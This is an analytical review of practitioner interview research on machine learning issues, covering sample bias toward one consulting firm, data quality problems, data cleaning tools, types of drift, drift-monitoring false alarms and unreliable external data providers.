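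The intervals for the top five overlap almost completely, so their order means very little. In 2023, the business metric came first with 14 of 20 answers (70%, with an interval of roughly 48% to 85%). In 2024, it received one answer fewer and came third. The 2024 ranking of the top issue is based on only 12 people's answers, because the other nine skipped the question. The 2024 results also contain a small error, since the row for offline evaluation (1.1) adds up to 22 answers from 21 respondents.

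The gap between the top five issues and slow answers is large enough to take more seriously. Côté and colleagues suggest that people don't think of efficiency as a problem when they already know how to deal with it. This would also help explain why the interviewees offered no remedy for any of the five most common issues except the one about data providers. However, the practitioner who preferred A/B testing to simulation described a way around one of the other four.

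### The weight of one company

About 40% of the interviews in the analysis were with MoovAI employees. Côté and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may apply only to small firms that build systems for other companies. Consultants work with data that someone else collected and have to convince clients that the result was worth paying for, so they may be especially likely to complain about missing documentation and sceptical managers.

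The team replies that MoovAI's staff have worked on many projects for different clients, that the other interviewees came from companies of all sizes, and that the questionnaire provided a check. The variety of companies is a good reason to believe that the issues exist outside MoovAI, but it is weaker evidence of how common they are. The questionnaire is a weak check because it also went to MoovAI employees, and the team used the company's knowledge of similar cases to test what interviewees said about causes. MoovAI also helped fund the project, according to the 2022 plan, and was looking for a better tool to assess the quality of models.

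Reporting the results separately for MoovAI and everyone else would show how much the company's experience shaped the list. Outsiders would have trouble doing this because the published transcripts omit company names.

### A comparison with technical debt in Brazil

A smaller study from Brazil supports the complaint about accuracy. In *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025) asked nine practitioners which of 34 possible issues lead to technical debt in machine learning code. The researchers had drawn up the list by taking common tasks, such as choosing an evaluation metric, and considering what would happen if developers skipped them or did them incompletely or wrongly. In two group discussions, the practitioners kept 30 of the issues and rated 24 as highly relevant.

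Only one issue about evaluating models remained, an incomplete choice of metrics, and the practitioners rated it highly relevant. Ximenes and colleagues explain that a model can score well on a metric that does not match the project's goals and then perform poorly in use. The Canadian interviewees described a very similar problem. One of the Brazilian practitioners had also compared two models without realising that they used different versions of a dataset, a mistake that was hard to notice "because the model was working".

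Ximenes and colleagues conclude that data preparation is the most critical stage, with 14 of the 24 highly relevant issues. But half of the original 34 issues were about data preparation, so it was likely to have the most. The practitioners rated 14 of those 17 as highly relevant, compared with 10 of the 17 from other stages, a much smaller difference. The list also left out deployment and monitoring, which the researchers said do not usually involve writing machine learning code, so it could not confirm or contradict what Côté and colleagues found about simulations, slow answers or incompatible libraries. Ximenes and colleagues add that some of the discussions were more about accuracy than about maintaining code.

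### Systems built on language models

The Canadian interviews ended in February 2023, before most companies had much experience with large language models. Developers who build on these models report some of the same problems. One developer quoted in *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) said bugs in the model's responses were hard for a colleague to re-create. Saving the input, which helped with the daily embeddings, may not be enough, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The team would also need to save the response, the settings and the exact version of the model.

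Other problems in *Testing the Untestable?* have no close match among the 18 issues. One model's output was sometimes not in the format that the rest of the program required. Another model, asked for recipes based on a photograph, listed ingredients not in the picture. A third suggested the same outfit whatever the user asked for. In older systems, developers usually decide what form a model's output can take, such as a price or one of ten digits. A language model produces free text, so the program that receives it needs its own checks.

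Khomh's group has moved on to agentic systems, in which a language model plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), Shah, Morovati and colleagues, including Khomh, classified the faults in such systems by type, symptom and root cause. They then searched for combinations that kept occurring together and found that faults often spread from one component to another. The recurring patterns involved structured data, software dependencies and the system's record of its current state. These patterns cannot prove that one fault caused another, but they suggest where developers might look when the symptom is in a different component from the fault.

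Shah and colleagues checked their classification with 145 practitioners, who considered it representative but suggested saying more about coordination between agents and about observability, meaning how well developers can see what a system is doing while it runs. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) draws on public reports from developers, as does an earlier analysis of 994 GitHub issues from 15 language-model projects. Such reports are far more numerous than interviews and don't depend on memory, but they miss problems that developers never make public, such as a manager's doubts about a metric.

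## What practitioners said goes wrong with data

Côté and colleagues sorted the interviews into 18 issues and also counted how many people had encountered each kind of data problem. The table lists the most common kinds in the 2024 version, with counts out of 36 interviewees.

| Problem | Interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 16 | An empty field |
| Inaccurate features (the inputs to a model) | 12 | A misspelled word |
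| Unrepresentative data, including drift | 11 | Sales records from before the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Wrong labels | 9 | An image that someone misread |
| Missing descriptions of the data | 9 | A column with no units |
| Duplicate records | 8 | Two records for one customer |
| Badly formatted values | 6 | Commas and periods both serving as decimal marks |

The 2023 version has the same figures for missing values, unrepresentative data and wrong labels, but lists 13 people instead of 12 for inaccurate features. The figures show how many people had encountered a problem at least once, not how often it occurred or how much harm it did.

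No interviewee reported a problem that the team classed as unintended bias, but this does not show that the data were unbiased. People report only the problems they notice, and a biased model can do well on its test data. Suppose a model learns from the decisions of recruiters who unfairly rejected many women. The test examples come from the same recruiters, so the model scores well by repeating their unfairness. Someone would have to compare the results for men and women to find the problem, and the study does not report how many practitioners had made such comparisons.

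The count of zero also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team recorded no cases of annotation bias either, although several interviewees described people labelling the same thing differently. It counted those cases as inconsistent labels. It might likewise have counted a dataset with too few women as unrepresentative data.

### Why judging a dataset is slow

The most common issue in the 2024 questionnaire (1.4) was deciding, before building a model, whether a dataset is good enough to use. Many errors look like ordinary values, so finding them requires knowledge of the subject. A hotel price of $0, for instance, may be a typing error or a free night for a loyal customer. Poor documentation makes such cases harder to settle, and large datasets contain too many of them to check by hand.

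One interviewee had tried several tools for estimating data quality, but they took so much time that she preferred to throw away any data that looked suspicious. This can make the remaining data less representative if the suspicious records have something in common, such as coming from the same hospital. Another interviewee wanted to "just push one button and understand the data quality".

None of the interviewees had a remedy. Côté and colleagues recommend error detectors that need little preparation and tools that draw charts of the data. They also suggest using automatic model-building software to see how accurate a model trained on the data could be. That would save time, but if the labels are wrong, a good score only means the model can reproduce them.

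### Automated data cleaning

The same group has reviewed research on finding and repairing errors in data. In *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) summarise 101 papers from 2016 to 2022 and make 24 recommendations for future work. They divide the field into six activities: correcting features, correcting labels, matching duplicates, detecting outliers, filling in missing values, and handling several kinds of error together.

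About a third of the papers concern features and another third concern labels. Only 3% concern filling in missing values, which more interviewees had encountered than any other problem. The search terms may explain part of this gap, because they included "label cleaning" but nothing specific to missing values.

Côté and colleagues point out that no single tool detects every error. Some researchers therefore run several simple tools, such as a rule check and an outlier detector, and train a model to combine their results. This works less well when the tools tend to make the same mistakes.

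Language models can clean data without hand-written rules. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) planted errors in three public datasets and gave the datasets to four models from 2024 and early 2025. The models could correct values that made no sense given the rest of the row, but they missed patterns across rows. None detected that the researchers had added 10 to the lead time of every hotel booking in one year. The task was hard for people too, since data scientists who spent an hour on the hotel data achieved no improvement.

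Later models are more capable, but some rely heavily on facts learned in training about the items in a table. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested eight language models on a table of films in which some cells held a range of years instead of a single release year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 91% of the years for real films, but 18% after the researchers replaced the names with invented ones. The ranges stayed the same, and choosing the middle year of each would have been correct for 167 of 190 films (88%).

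A company's customer records are more like the invented films than the real ones, so scores on public datasets may overstate how well a model would clean those records. The answer keys can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that one tool received credit for 461 repairs in a table of medical articles, but 434 of them (94%) only reproduced a date conversion in the answer key.

### Collecting data by hand and by machine

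Collecting data by hand is slow, and people make mistakes. Interviewees had seen misspelled words, wrong values pasted into a dataset and images with incorrect labels. Even careful people can disagree. For example, one person may record a temperature as hot when another would call it mild.

Automated collection avoids most of these problems by applying the same procedure every time, but it can stop working. A broken script usually affects more records than a person's slip, because it affects every record until someone notices. Small changes to a web page broke the programs that copied data from it, and sensors and scheduled scripts failed. Nobody was monitoring one team's script, so the team took several days to discover that it had failed, and in the meantime its model trained only on old data.

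Interviewees also described data pipelines that could not handle missing values, extreme values or values of the wrong type (6.3). This usually led to poor predictions, and in one case to a crash. Poor predictions may be the worse outcome, because they are easier to miss than a crash. The interviewees had no remedy for fragile pipelines.

### Data drift, concept drift and annotation drift

A model can get worse even when data collection works perfectly, because the world changes (6.1). Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs X. Concept drift is a change in F, the function that maps X to the correct outputs Y.

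For an example of data drift, suppose the bank's digit reader misreads 1% of digits in light scans and 6% in dark scans. If 10% of scans are dark, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

New scanners then raise the share of dark scans to 50%, and the error rate rises to

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%

The correct answer for each image is the same as before, but difficult images have become more common.

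As an example of concept drift, suppose a model has learned that houses cost $3,000 per square metre, so it values a 100-square-metre house at $300,000. If prices rise by 10%, the house sells for $330,000 and the model's estimate is $30,000 too low, even though the houses on the market are the same size as before.

Annotation drift is a change in how people record or label data. It can happen when a team changes its labelling procedure or when new people join. Suppose a factory inspector labels scratches longer than 2 mm as defects, and her replacement uses a limit of 1 mm. A 1.5 mm scratch that used to be acceptable is now labelled a defect, which looks like concept drift in the data even though the product has not changed.

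Côté and colleagues say a team in this position should define a way to convert old labels to the new standard. The factory could do this if it had kept the length of each scratch, but not from the labels alone. One interviewee had lost a lot of data because there was no way to convert it.

### When retraining fails

Practitioners commonly responded to drift by automatically retraining their models on the latest data. Two found that this did not restore performance after COVID-19 suddenly changed people's behaviour. Suppose a shop retrains its sales model every month on the previous 24 months of data. One month into a lockdown, 23 of those months reflect the old habits, so the model mostly learns those. Training on the latest month alone would avoid this but leave too few examples. One interviewee said her team just had to wait "until enough time goes by".

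Another interviewee had seen concept drift that retraining could not fix. Drift can make some of a model's inputs useless. For example, distance from the city centre may become a poor predictor of rent if most people start working from home. The team then needs different inputs as well as newer data.

### Whether drift monitoring works

Drift is also a common complaint in medicine. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, another interview study, lists new treatment guidelines and changes of laboratory equipment among its causes. Hospitals and other users often learn the correct answers late or not at all, so they can't simply track a model's accuracy. They can monitor its inputs instead, but this may produce false alarms.

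One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), divides an input's values into bins. It compares the share of recent records in each bin, qᵢ, with the share in older reference data, pᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The index is 0 when the shares are identical, and a standard alarm threshold is 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it did so on fewer than two days on average.

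Singh used only one dataset, but a general property of the index explains the result. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/n for n records. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the threshold, and for 200 it is 0.045.

Real changes in the inputs can also be harmless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that testing inputs one at a time can therefore lead to unnecessary retraining. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found such a case in data on fraudulent transactions, where 190 of 428 inputs had shifted but performance did not consistently fall.

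Dasari's main experiment compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining when an alarm detected an increase in a model's errors. Each simulated model could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. After sudden drift in artificial data, models on a schedule were right 70% of the time, compared with about 62% and 61% for models using two kinds of alarm. One alarm often used up the permitted retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift began, and the other mostly missed gradual drift. When the model also learned from each new record as it arrived, choosing a schedule or an alarm made no practical difference. The experiment used a simple linear model and assumed that correct answers arrived immediately.

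Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found the reverse with records from 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted which patients would die in hospital within two weeks, and they monitored the pattern of its predictions for changes, which does not require knowing who died. They detected no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but using a moving 14-day window, they detected one in April 2020, during the first lockdown.

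Updating the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or not updating it. The reported gain over not updating is 0.44, which is implausibly large on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

The strict limit on retraining in Dasari's simulations may explain part of the disagreement, because each false alarm used up one of the few retrainings allowed. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of forecasts of computing capacity, found that retraining when drift was detected required about half as many retrainings as a monthly schedule, but accuracy improved in some cases and fell in others. A team can compare the two approaches by simulating both on its own past data.

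### Data from outside providers

Practitioners also depended on data from other companies, whose services sometimes went down or changed without warning (6.2). One interviewee said that most of a provider's customers don't mind occasional interruptions, but a machine learning system may be unable to make a prediction without the data. Providers also changed units or formats, for example from British dates to Unix time, which counts the seconds since 1970.

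In one case, a weather service corrected old records that a broken sensor had made inaccurate, and did not tell its users. Suppose the sensor read 3 °C too low, and a model learned from its records to predict demand for heating:

| True temperature | Recorded temperature | Heating demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 7 °C | 50 units |
| 13 °C | 10 °C | 41 units |

The model learns to predict 41 units when the recorded temperature is 10 °C. The provider then repairs the sensor and corrects the old records. The next time a day is 10 °C, the model receives the right temperature but still predicts 41 units, 9 too few. Retraining on the corrected records would solve the problem, but the team first has to find out that the records have changed.

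### What practitioners did about unreliable data

The table shows how many interviewees Côté and colleagues name as using each practice. The study did not measure how well the practices worked.

| Practice | Interviewees | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid unreliable data sources | 4 | A reliable source can change later |
| Get the same data from more than one provider | 2 | If two providers disagree, either could be wrong |
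| Monitor data sources and send alerts | 4 | People may ignore frequent alerts |
| Warn users that predictions may be worse than usual | 1 | The team must detect the fault first |
| Return to an earlier model when new training data are bad | 1 | The earlier model may be out of date |
| Give data collectors a standard procedure and clear guidelines | 2 | Older records may follow different rules |

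One interviewee who used alerts said clients who got too many "may just shut it down". Using several data providers is most helpful when one of them goes down. It is less useful for catching errors if the providers all rely on the same original source, such as a weather station.

Côté and colleagues also recommend practices that no interviewee reported using. They advise teams to check how good a provider's customer support is before relying on its data, and to explain to the people who produce data how much a model depends on them. They also encourage providers to number the versions of their interfaces, so that customers can keep using an old version while adapting to a new one.

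Version numbers on the interface might not have revealed the weather service's corrections, since the data's format could have stayed the same. Checks on new readings could also have missed them. A more direct safeguard would be to keep a copy of the training data and regularly compare it with the provider's current records.
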